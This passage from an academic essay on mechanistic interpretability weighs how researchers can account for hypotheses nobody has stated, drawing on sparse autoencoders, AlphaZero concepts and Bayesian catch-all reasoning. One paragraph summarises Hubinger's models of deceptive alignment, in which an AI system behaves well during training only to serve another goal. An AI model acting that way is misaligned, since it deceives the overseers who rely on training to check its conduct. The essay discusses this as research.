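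These experiments show that the model's calculation uses the day represented on the circle, but not that the model adds two days by rotating around the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Feucht and colleagues, which found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to compute the answer.

A hypothesis that one method cannot express can also be easy to state in another. The weekday circle lies in a plane, so distributed alignment search could align it with a variable for the day by using two dimensions. The circle is a problem only for people who expect each concept to have its own direction.

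### What later work found about curved representations

Bhalla and colleagues looked for other curved structures in Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote prompts in which one concept varied, such as temperature, age or colour, and found that the activations formed smooth curves or surfaces on which nearby points had similar meanings. The activations for colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface that reflects hue and lightness. When they moved the activations from one value towards another, the model's output changed smoothly.

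They then asked how sparse autoencoders represent such shapes. A few directions could span the whole shape and all be active at every point on it, or many directions could each cover a small patch. They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text and found an unhelpful mixture, in which many partly redundant directions covered each shape. In the case of calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some directions that were active on years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Someone who looked at any one of these directions would not guess that the model represents years along a curve.

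This affects the search for such shapes as well as their description. Engels and colleagues grouped directions that point in similar ways, but two directions that cover different parts of a curve need not be similar. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways to group features on three known shapes. Grouping by similarity of direction failed to separate the shapes, while two measures of which features are active together worked best. One of these measures also revealed a structure the researchers had not looked for, which tracks how much error and imprecision a scientific text describes. A method that allows more kinds of answer can therefore suggest hypotheses nobody had proposed. However, Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping an unreliable workaround until somebody designs a method that looks for shapes directly.

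A researcher who draws a smooth curve through seven weekdays assumes that the points between them mean something. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this. The phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activations slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved them towards Tuesday. They suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

Gupta and colleagues tested this in three models and found that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate states. Their main results, from Llama-3.1-8B, are as follows:

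- Clock times did shift the activations around the circle, but by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size.
- Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by between one and two hours.
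- Small changes to the activations had little effect on later layers near each of the seven days, and a much larger effect between them.
- When a sentence expressed uncertainty between two days, the activations moved inwards towards the centre and stayed close to the line for one of the days.

They also took 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. The preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together by a large amount, but once the researchers subtracted this shared shift, seven clusters remained with few activations between them.

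They warn that they studied only one circle and that weekdays are a discrete concept. Continuous concepts such as colour and temperature would be a fairer test of whether models use continuous curves. It is also unclear whether low sensitivity to small changes reliably marks the activations that a model normally produces. Gupta and colleagues got smooth changes when they intervened close to the output but abrupt steps when they intervened at an early layer, so the smooth outputs Bhalla and colleagues saw do not settle whether models use such curves.

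If the circle is really seven spokes, it is closer to the original picture than it first seemed. Each day would have its own direction, and the distance from the centre would reflect how clearly the text indicates the day. A dictionary with seven weekday features could describe that fairly well, though it would leave out the circular order. In this case, researchers first considered too few kinds of hypothesis, and then some of them read too much into the new kind.

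### Human, machine and alien concepts

People already have the concepts of weekdays, years and colours. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider networks that use concepts people lack. They compare the set of concepts a machine understands with the set a human interpreter understands. The interpreter can understand the machine's concepts immediately if they all belong to the human set, but people don't naturally grasp concepts outside it.

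Some unfamiliar concepts may become clear with effort, a good explanation or a translation into familiar terms. An alien concept is one that no translation can make understandable and that also matters to the network's computation. Even many incomprehensible quirks would cause little trouble for interpretability if they had no important effect on what the network does.

Unlike the shapes that sparse autoencoders break up, an alien concept could lie along a single direction. A feature dictionary could list it perfectly, but nobody would be able to say what it stands for.

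Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that this seldom happens the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligences, given as much time as they need, concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. The weak form is that they can understand most of what is important. The idea comes partly from the physicist David Deutsch and resembles the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Similarly, perhaps any mind that can explain things well enough can understand any other mind of the same class.

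They acknowledge that they don't argue for the truth of either form. They also leave it to later work to define which intelligences the principle covers and how to measure "most" of a network's behaviour. But they think that if even the weak form is false, mechanistic interpretability faces obstacles it can't overcome, and researchers should consider working on something else.

Even the strong form wouldn't solve the problem of unconceived alternatives, because people may not have thought of every explanation they could understand. Darwin, for example, could have understood Galton's theory of a common cause but didn't think of it. The principle implies only that people need not miss a hypothesis forever.

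The weak form also depends on how one measures "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest the share of variance explained as one possible measure. By that measure, a concept that a network uses on one in a million inputs counts for little, even if it matters a great deal on those inputs.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many of its internal representations nevertheless correspond closely to human chess concepts.

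Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts outside the overlap. They began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero of somewhat different strength disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to be difficult. In each position, AlphaZero searches through possible sequences of moves and settles on one. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the choice, and that it lies along a direction $v$ in the activations. They looked for the direction with the smallest total weight that satisfies

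$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\qquad\text{for every move }t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ are the activations after move $t$ of the chosen sequence and $z_t^{-}$ are those for a sequence AlphaZero rejected. In other words, the concept is at least as present at every step of the chosen plan. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

The procedure finds concepts without anyone having to hypothesize them first. It produced many directions, which the researchers filtered in two steps. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept and kept only the concepts it could learn. This removed 97.6% of them. Next, they kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

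Four leading grandmasters then took part in the study: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives the scores as percentages and doesn't say which player got which. The puzzle counts below are calculated from those percentages.

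| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5, of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7, of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5, of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7, of 16 |

All four players improved. Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24, although the fourth player gained only one. Their comments suggest that they learned something. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop in the natural way, while AlphaZero first used it to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever".

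Schut and colleagues compared each player only with their own earlier performance, and they acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Some of the gain could therefore come from easier puzzles or from practice in thinking like AlphaZero. They made a stricter comparison for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from a concept's own examples than from random positions.

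Matching AlphaZero's move is also an imperfect sign of understanding. Players sometimes mentioned its move in their notes and then chose another. On one concept, a player found the right move before the teaching and the wrong one after it. Schut and colleagues thought this player hadn't learned the concept, perhaps because it was inherently difficult or needed more examples.

The study shows that a concept can be absent from human play and still be learnable, which is evidence against the view that anything new in a machine is alien. It is much weaker evidence about how common alien concepts are, because the researchers selected concepts that a student could learn. The 97.6% of concepts they discarded aren't evidence that alien concepts are common either, since these could include concepts the student already knew and ones that applied to only a single position. The concepts they taught were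 also often new combinations of ideas that human players already use, like the provocative bishop move. The search, like a sparse autoencoder, could find only concepts that lie along single directions.

### New words for machine concepts

In their AlphaZero study, Schut and colleagues used examples because they had no words for the concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes that people coin such words. Kim co-wrote both papers.

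A new word would let people refer to a concept, discuss it, and include it in a hypothesis. Biologists used the word "gene" this way decades before they knew what genes were made of. But people who agree on how to apply a word to familiar inputs might still disagree about a new one, which would mean they haven't learned the concept that the network uses. Coining words also can't establish that people can learn every machine concept. At most, it lets researchers test whether people can learn a particular one.

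### Telling the obstacles apart

When researchers fail to interpret something, they often can't tell why. Engels and colleagues, for example, could interpret only a few of the multi-dimensional features they looked for, and they didn't know the reason. There may be few such features to find, their grouping method may have missed some, they may have failed to recognise others, or most may need more than two dimensions.

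A feature that looks alien may be part of something familiar. Bhalla and colleagues warn that people who inspect single directions may find no meaning in them, or a false one, when the meaning belongs to a group of directions. For example, someone who saw only a feature that is active on 1904, 1914 and 1924 might find it baffling until she saw the rest of the curve that represents years.

Researchers therefore have reason to try a method that allows more kinds of answer before concluding that people lack the concept. If several such methods fail, and so do attempts to teach the concept by example, it becomes more plausible that the concept is alien. But researchers could never be certain, because an explanation that nobody has found yet looks the same as one that nobody can understand.

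## How much probability to leave for hypotheses nobody has stated

A researcher who can't name a missing hypothesis can still ask how likely it is that one exists and how much that should lower her confidence in the hypothesis she accepts. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, seems suited to this question, but it requires a probability for every hypothesis that could be true. Philosophers therefore add a catch-all hypothesis, which states that none of the hypotheses formulated so far is true.

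### The catch-all in Bayes' theorem

Suppose a network computes (a + b) × c and a researcher has two candidate algorithms, add-first and multiply-first, which adds a × c to b × c. She carries out an interchange intervention on the neurons that would hold a + b, and the output changes as add-first predicts. If A is add-first, M is multiply-first, C is the catch-all and E is this result, Bayes' theorem is

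$$P(A\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid A)P(A)}{P(E\mid A)P(A)+P(E\mid M)P(M)+P(E\mid C)P(C)}$$

P(A) is the prior, her probability for add-first before the test, and P(A | E) is the posterior, her probability afterwards. P(E | A) is the likelihood, the probability of the result if the network adds first.

She gives the two algorithms priors of 0.45 each and leaves 0.10 for the catch-all. The result had a likelihood of 0.9 under add-first and 0.09 under multiply-first. The add-first likelihood is below 1 because she might have picked slightly the wrong neurons. The first two products in the denominator are therefore 0.405 and 0.0405. The third is 0.10 times P(E | C), which she doesn't know.

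She can't calculate the catch-all's likelihood either. Add-first implies something about what the swap will do, but the catch-all covers every other algorithm, and some of these would always produce the result while others never would. Its likelihood is the average of the result's probability under each of these algorithms, weighted by how probable each algorithm is, and she can't work out that average without a list of them. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) explain in *New Theory about Old Evidence* that the catch-all has no content beyond "none of the explicitly formulated hypotheses".

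She can at least work out the limits. The posterior of add-first is 0.405 / 0.4455, or about 0.91, if the unstated algorithms could never produce the result, and 0.405 / 0.5455, or about 0.74, if they would always produce it. Leaving out the catch-all and giving each stated algorithm a prior of 0.5 also yields 0.91, so researchers who compare only their own candidates get the highest figure in this range.

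The range depends heavily on the prior. If she had left 0.50 for the catch-all and given each algorithm 0.25, the posterior of add-first could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.91.

### Repeating the same test

More evidence doesn't necessarily narrow the range. The table gives the posterior of add-first after one, three and ten results of the same kind, starting from the original priors and assuming the tests are independent.

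| If the network runs an unstated algorithm, the predicted result occurs | After 1 result | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.91 | 0.999 | Almost 1 |
| As often as under add-first (0.9) | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Always | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

In the middle row, the tests soon eliminate multiply-first, and further tests don't help. Each result multiplies the weights of add-first and the catch-all by 0.9, so the odds between them stay at their prior value of 4.5 to 1. In the bottom row, further results eventually lower the probability of add-first, because the unstated algorithms make those results slightly more probable than add-first does.

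In practice, some of the unstated algorithms would fail the test. Suppose half of the catch-all's 0.10 probability belongs to algorithms that do as well on the test as add-first, and half to algorithms that do as badly as multiply-first. Repeated results then raise the posterior of add-first towards 0.90 but never above it.

For example, in the group-multiplication task, repeating the matrix team's tests on more groups did little to separate the matrix account from the coset account, which explains most of the same evidence. Stander and colleagues separated the two by changing the neurons, which they had reason to try because their own coset account predicted the results. A researcher who has only one account in mind may not think of the test that would count against it.

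### Holding probability in reserve

A researcher could avoid the difficulty by giving the catch-all hypothesis a prior of zero, but then no evidence could raise its probability. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against this in what he called Cromwell's rule, which reserves probabilities of zero and one for logical falsehoods and truths.

The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that scientists include a catch-all hypothesis to stay open-minded, but not assign it a probability. Scientists usually set a theory's prior by comparing it with other theories, and the catch-all isn't a theory they could compare with anything.

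John Earman discussed a version in which scientists "shave off" some of the catch-all's probability for each new theory and leave the older theories' probabilities unchanged. He was not satisfied with this, partly because later theories get less and less. If the catch-all starts at 0.10 and each new theory takes half of what remains, the fifth gets about 0.003. He worried that a theory starting so low would not have much of a chance, however good it was. He also thought that shaving off describes scientific revolutions badly, because a revolution can change which theories are possible.

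Wenmackers and Romeijn try to keep the reservoir without this drawback, in what they call open-minded Bayesianism. They give the catch-all a prior greater than zero but never specify it. Many calculations don't need the number, because it cancels when one divides one posterior by another:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(M\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid A)P(A)}{P(E\mid M)P(M)}=\frac{0.405}{0.0405}=10$$

Add-first is ten times as probable as multiply-first, whatever the catch-all's prior and likelihood. The philosopher Wesley Salmon recommended comparing theories this way in a 1990 paper on Thomas Kuhn and Bayes.

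Their main example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a clean kitchen infects 1% of dishes and a careless one 20%. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of one in ten billion if the kitchen is clean and about 3 in 10,000 if it is careless. If she started out undecided between these two hypotheses and considers no others, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would have made five positives certain. If the three hypotheses have equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

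The inspector orders no more dishes, so her probabilities change only because she has thought of something. Standard Bayesianism has no step for this, since it changes probabilities only in response to evidence and gives any hypothesis outside the original list a probability of zero. Wenmackers and Romeijn add a rule for new hypotheses. The inspector sets a prior for the new hypothesis retroactively, works out what the old evidence implies for it, and scales down the probabilities of the old hypotheses so that the ratios between them stay the same. When she isn't adding a hypothesis, she can leave the catch-all out of her calculations and state her probabilities on the assumption that the truth is on her list.

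The posterior depends heavily on how she sets the new prior. Suppose the researcher with two algorithms thinks of a third that also gives the result a likelihood of 0.9. If she now gives all three equal priors, the posterior of add-first falls from 0.91 to 0.48. If she instead takes a prior of 0.05 for the third algorithm out of the catch-all, as in the version Earman discussed, and ignores whatever else the catch-all contains, the posterior of add-first falls only to 0.83. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the second method gives the third algorithm a lower prior because she thought of it later, which has nothing to do with whether the network runs it.

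The inspector also had a good reason to look for another hypothesis, because five positives out of five were improbable under both of her original ones. Researchers get no such warning when a result fits their hypothesis well, and the evidence for the matrix account fitted it very well.

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that open-minded Bayesianism yields only conditional beliefs, which temporarily suppose that the true theory is among those under consideration. The approach therefore doesn't answer van Fraassen's bad-lot objection, since a hypothesis can be ten times as probable as its only stated rival and still be improbable. An interpretability team that followed their advice would report that its proposed algorithm is ten times as probable as the other one it tested, but would not say how likely the network is to run either.

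*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) identifies another drawback. If an ordinary Bayesian's list includes the true hypothesis, her predictions are guaranteed to approach its predictions as evidence accumulates. The original form of open-minded Bayesianism loses this guarantee because people could keep inventing false hypotheses to fit the existing data, each of which looks excellent until new data arrive. The paper restores the guarantee by giving a new hypothesis no advantage for data that came in before anyone proposed it.

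This matters in interpretability, where a researcher can easily write an algorithm to fit the interventions she has already run. The repaired version would require her to test it on new ones. But the same restriction would stop the food inspector from concluding anything about her test strips until she tested them, which seems too strict when the old evidence so strongly favors one side.

### Hubinger's case for specific models

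Specific hypotheses can be useful even to someone who expects the catch-all to be true. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues this in *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, using the example of whether advanced AI systems will internally run an explicit search, in which they consider possible actions and pick the best, or will do something weirder and more complicated. He would bet on "something weirder" every time, but he points out that this option is probable only because it covers so many possibilities, and that it therefore yields hardly any predictions. A specific model that is literally false can still predict well if it bears some resemblance to what the system does.

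Stanford's argument doesn't undermine this use of models, since Hubinger doesn't ask anyone to believe them. When people doubt that AI systems will run an explicit search, he usually asks them for a better model. This resembles Kitcher's demand for a rival, but it is reasonable here because he wants a replacement that makes predictions, and he doesn't claim that his own model is true if nobody has one.

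Hubinger also recommends building several independent models and checking whether their predictions agree. He did this for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. In one of his models, the outcome of training depends heavily on what happens along the way, and in another it hardly does. He thinks both are probably wrong, but their similar predictions made him more confident in the prediction.

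After one test, in the worst case for add-first, Bayes' theorem gives posterior probabilities of 0.74 for add-first, 0.07 for multiply-first and 0.18 for the catch-all. If both stated algorithms imply that the network will answer a certain new question correctly, the probability of a correct answer is at least 0.82, even if every unstated algorithm would get it wrong. Researchers therefore don't need to choose between the stated algorithms to make this prediction, but they still have to allow for the catch-all's probability of 0.18.

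It also helps less when the models agree because they share an assumption. Two algorithms by the same researcher could make the same mistake because both store each variable along a single direction.

Readers of Hubinger's post disagreed with him on several points. One had gone into biology expecting a mess, found living systems much more orderly, and thought the same had happened with neural networks. But this reader added that the simple structure researchers find often isn't the one they had guessed, which supports Hubinger's larger point that the first guess is usually wrong. Another replied that interpretability work had not revealed so much simplicity. A third thought that wrong models predict well only when something else limits the possible outcomes. In this reader's view, training limits the outcomes for an AI system, which has to do well on its training objective however it works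 inside. Nothing comparable limits the far future, so different stories about it lead to entirely different predictions.

### The no-alternatives argument

One way to reduce the catch-all's share, rather than just work around it, is to look hard for rivals and find none. Some physicists reason this way about string theory, a proposed account of the fundamental constituents of matter that they can't test with present technology. They trust it partly because decades of work have turned up no comparable alternative.

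Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that such a failure can count as evidence. Their proof concerns a hypothesis H that solves some scientific problem, and it uses four variables:

- T is whether H is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- F is the fact that scientists have looked hard for an alternative to H and have not found one.
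- Y is the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. An alternative must fit the existing data, respect the theoretical constraints that scientists accept, and make different predictions about some future experiments.
- D is the difficulty of the problem, including how clever the scientists are and what resources they have.

A hypothesis doesn't imply anything about whether scientists will find a rival to it, so their failure to find one can only support it indirectly. If few alternatives exist, scientists are more likely to find none, and the hypothesis is more likely to be right. In *Assessing Scientific Theories*, Dardashti and Hartmann compare this to yellow fingers and heart disease. Yellow fingers don't cause heart disease, but they are evidence of it because smoking causes both.

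The proof makes five assumptions:

1. If one already knows how many alternatives exist, learning that scientists have found none doesn't change the probability of T.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of the problem.
3. More alternatives never make it more likely that scientists find none, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make H more probable.
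5. For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the larger one makes a failed search less likely at some level of difficulty and also makes H less probable.

It follows that P(T | F) is greater than P(T). The reason is visible in the formula for the difference between P(T and F) and P(T)P(F):

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq k}\sum_{j} d_j\,y_i\,y_k\,(t_i-t_k)(f_{ij}-f_{kj})$$

Here $y_i$ is the probability that i alternatives exist, $d_j$ is the probability that the difficulty is j, $t_i$ is the probability of T given i alternatives, and $f_{ij}$ is the probability of finding no alternatives when i exist and the difficulty is j. Assumptions 3 and 4 ensure that neither bracket is negative when k is larger than i, and that neither is positive when k is smaller. Their product is therefore never negative, and assumption 5 makes at least one product positive. The result holds even for someone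 who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as she isn't certain of it.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a team thinks its algorithm is equally likely to have one serious rival or nine, and that its chance of being right is 1 in 2 if there is one rival and 1 in 10 if there are nine. The algorithm then starts with a 0.30 probability of being right. If the team's search for rivals would find nothing 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there are nine, a failed search raises that probability to 0.42.

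Suppose there is also an even chance that the problem is too hard for the team, so that it would find no rivals however many exist. The failed search then raises the probability of the algorithm only to 0.34, while the probability that the problem is too hard rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that failure to find a rival may support the claim that a problem is too complicated for present science more strongly than it supports the theory. Whether it does depends on probabilities that scientists may set differently.

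### Objections to the argument

The number of alternatives and the difficulty of the problem may well be related, contrary to assumption 2. A problem that is hard because the network is large might also allow more algorithms. But Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general version of the theorem that doesn't require this independence, so the argument is weaker elsewhere.

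Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, disputes the link between the number of alternatives and the probability of the theory. He asks why a theory should be less probable if it has a million rivals than if it has a hundred. Dawid and colleagues say that scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick the true theory from those that fit the data. Van Basshuysen replies that scientists don't pick theories at random. He thinks the link needs either an appeal to the scientists' authority or a rule that all the possible theories are equally probable, and that anyone who insists on empirical evidence will accept neither. The no alternatives argument would then convince only people who already believed that non-empirical evidence can support a theory.

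He also offers a counterexample, but it uses the same evidence twice. It has ten equally probable hypotheses, five that imply some background claim and five that imply it is false. When one of the first five drops out, the probability of the background claim falls from 0.50 to about 0.44. He argues that this fall should make the other four less probable than before, although they now have fewer rivals. But the background claim became less probable only because the first hypothesis dropped out. An ordinary Bayesian calculation raises each of the nine survivors from 0.10 to about 0.11. His own figures add up to slightly more than 1.

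A sounder example could still make his point. If the experiment that rules out one algorithm also suggests that the network doesn't store variables along single directions, it counts against every remaining candidate that assumes such storage. If the favourite is one of them, it can become less probable even though it has one fewer rival. For interpretability, the number of rivals therefore matters less than why they were eliminated.

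Others accept the theorem but question its importance. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, argues that the argument can't guarantee more than negligible support. In the example above, a team that began 99% sure its algorithm had nine rivals would raise the algorithm's probability only from 0.104 to 0.116, even if it knew the problem was within its abilities. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the argument can be significant given priors that are plausible in a successful research field.

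The original paper also sketches how scientists might use a field's past success to set their expectations about the number of alternatives. If similar theories in the same research programme have repeatedly made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, and scientists can assume the same about the new theory. Like Stanford's induction, which runs in the opposite direction, this inference needs a track record, and interpretability has hardly any. The group-multiplication task, where three accounts appeared in under two years, would suggest expecting more rivals.

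Dardashti and Hartmann think even slight support for a theory can be worth having because it may justify further work. They distinguish confirming a theory, which can mean raising its probability from 1% to 5%, from accepting it, which requires it to be at least more probable than not. Slight support would be enough for a team deciding which algorithm to investigate next, but it would do little for someone who has to rely on the algorithm.

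### What an interpretability team would have to report

The argument requires that people have searched for rivals and found none, and most interpretability studies don't show this. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that Alpaca might be using, which shows how well those four did but not whether anyone looked for a fifth. For most of 2023 nobody had published a rival to the matrix account of group multiplication, but this was little evidence that no rival existed, because people outside the field couldn't tell how many researchers were looking for one.

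Dardashti and Hartmann note that it is hard to establish that no alternative exists, because members of a scientific community may disagree about it. Agreement is informative only if they have explored the space of alternatives. A team that cites a failed search as evidence would therefore need to say who searched, for how long, with what methods, which algorithms they wrote down and rejected, and what they counted as a rival. If the team accepts only algorithms with linear alignment maps, a failed search supports its choice among linear hypotheses but has no bearing on nonlinear ones.

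The searchers' habits matter as well. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), an essay on quantum gravity, warns that cognitive and sociological biases shape the theories a community develops, and that the effect is stronger where experiments are lacking. Interpretability researchers can run experiments easily, but only on algorithms that someone has proposed. If everyone on the team learned the same mathematics and draws candidate algorithms from it, ten people may search little more widely than one. A search by people with different training, paid to prove the team wrong, would be better evidence of whether alternatives remain.

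Most importantly, the team would have to show that its search could have succeeded. A failed search is evidence that there are few rivals only if searches fail more often when there are few than when there are many. In the example, the search failed 80% of the time with few rivals and 20% of the time with many if the problem was within the team's reach, and the evidence became much weaker once there was an even chance that it wasn't. Teams can check whether their searches work by practising on networks whose algorithm somebody else knows. One group could build a network that runs an unusual algorithm and ask a second group, which doesn't know the algorithm, to explain the network. If the second group settles on a familiar algorithm that passes its tests and never thinks of the real one, its failure to find rivals elsewhere is very weak evidence that there are few. The check would be more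 convincing on networks close in size and task to the one that matters, because a team that succeeds on a toy network may still fail on a language model.

Even an excellent search for alternatives would support only a theory's empirical adequacy, not its truth, because Dawid and colleagues treat theories that make exactly the same predictions as one. If swaps are the only tests, the two algorithms that match the network that adds three numbers count as a single theory, so a failure to find alternatives can't show which of them the network runs.

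## Estimating how many hypotheses a search has missed

A team that cites a failed search for rival hypotheses as evidence needs to know how much such a search usually misses. Nobody can count hypotheses that nobody has formulated, but researchers can estimate indirectly how much they have missed. They can measure how much of the network their explanation fails to reproduce, compare what separate searches find, or try the search on a problem where somebody has already listed the answers. In a very small network they can list every candidate, as Méloux and colleagues did for XOR, but the number of candidates soon becomes too large as networks grow.

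### The unexplained remainder

The unexplained remainder is the part of a network's activations or behaviour that an explanation fails to reproduce. For a feature dictionary, researchers usually work it out from the explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $x$ stands for the activations, $\hat{x}$ for the dictionary's reconstruction of them and $\bar{x}$ for their average. The explained variance is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if it is no better than guessing the average every time. The remainder is whatever is missing from 1. For example, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained dictionaries of 16,384 directions on one layer of GPT-2. Their main type explained 89% of the variance, which leaves a remainder of 11%.

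Larger dictionaries leave less unexplained, but the error falls slowly as they grow. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for another layer of GPT-2. The largest had 128 times as many directions as the smallest, and its average squared error was 58% lower.

They also showed that part of a small dictionary's error comes from concepts it lacks. They added directions from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768. If adding a direction improved the reconstruction, that direction carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. Of the 1,536 directions, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 22% higher than elsewhere, and the larger dictionary's error was 13% higher.

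The unexplained part of each layer adds up when researchers try to explain a whole computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the neurons of an 18-layer language model with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. The model's most likely next word stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. The original model had got these prompts right without being very sure, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary text.

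To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one, so that the corrected model exactly reproduces the original output on that prompt. They draw its computation as an attribution graph, whose nodes are features, words of the prompt and outputs, and whose lines show how strongly each node influences the next. The added differences appear as error nodes, which influence later steps, but the graph doesn't show what produced their values.

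Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by how much each one matters for the output. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through any error node. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best of four types of transcoder had a completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617. The replacement score is lower because a path with several steps has several chances to include an error node. If each step had a 10% chance of starting at an error node, a path of five steps would avoid them all 59% of the time.

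These scores also depend on the input. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports them for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. Both scores rose with length, and the researchers have not established why. The scores cover only what the method is meant to explain. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues take attention patterns as given, so even a graph with a perfect score would not explain why the model moved information from one word to another.

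The usual measure for a circuit is how much of the network's performance remains when researchers switch off everything else. The result depends on how they switch it off. The post *an evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that if a part outside the circuit has the same non-zero activation on every input, setting that activation to zero is likely to make the circuit look very bad, while replacing it with the value from another input will make the circuit look very good.

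A circuit can also keep all of the performance and still leave out part of what the network uses. To detect this, researchers remove the same components from the circuit and from the full network and compare the results:

$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

Here $M$ is the full network, $C$ the circuit, $K$ the removed components and $F$ the performance. In a network where either of two nodes, A and B, is enough to produce the right output, the circuit that contains only A makes no errors. But if the experimenter removes A from both the network and the circuit, the network still gets every answer right through B, while the circuit, now empty, always outputs 0 and is right half the time. The difference of 0.5 shows that the circuit is incomplete.

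This test works only if the experimenter removes the right components, and a circuit with a thousand connections has far too many subsets to try. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proposes an approach that needs less computation and combines two kinds of intervention. If either of two nodes, A or B, is enough to produce the right answer, corrupting A during a normal run changes nothing because B still works. A search that only corrupts single nodes in normal runs would therefore miss both. But restoring only A or only B in a fully corrupted run brings back the right answer.

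The share of a model's behaviour that a circuit recovers also depends on which outputs researchers measure. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) found that a small part of a language model, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce its predictions for the most probable next words. A circuit that scores well on those words might contain little of the computation that produces the improbable ones.

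A large remainder shows that an explanation is missing something, but not whether researchers need a new hypothesis or only a better-trained dictionary. A small remainder is much weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because researchers can get one without explaining anything. If they treat every neuron as a feature, for example, there are no error nodes and the replacement score is 1.0, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes.

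In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly on activations from Gemma and Llama language models. They compared ordinary trained dictionaries with baselines in which they kept some parts at or near random values. The baselines explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary dictionaries, and scored 0.87 against 0.90 on a test of whether a written description of a direction predicts when it is active. These scores alone would give little reason to suspect that a dictionary's directions were close to random.

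Even a remainder of zero doesn't rule out a rival that also leaves nothing unexplained, as the two algorithms for adding three numbers do.

### Estimators from ecology

Ecologists face a similar problem when they have seen only some of the species in a forest and want to know how many live there, so they look at how often they have seen each one. They have probably missed few species if they have seen every one many times, and more if they have seen many only once.

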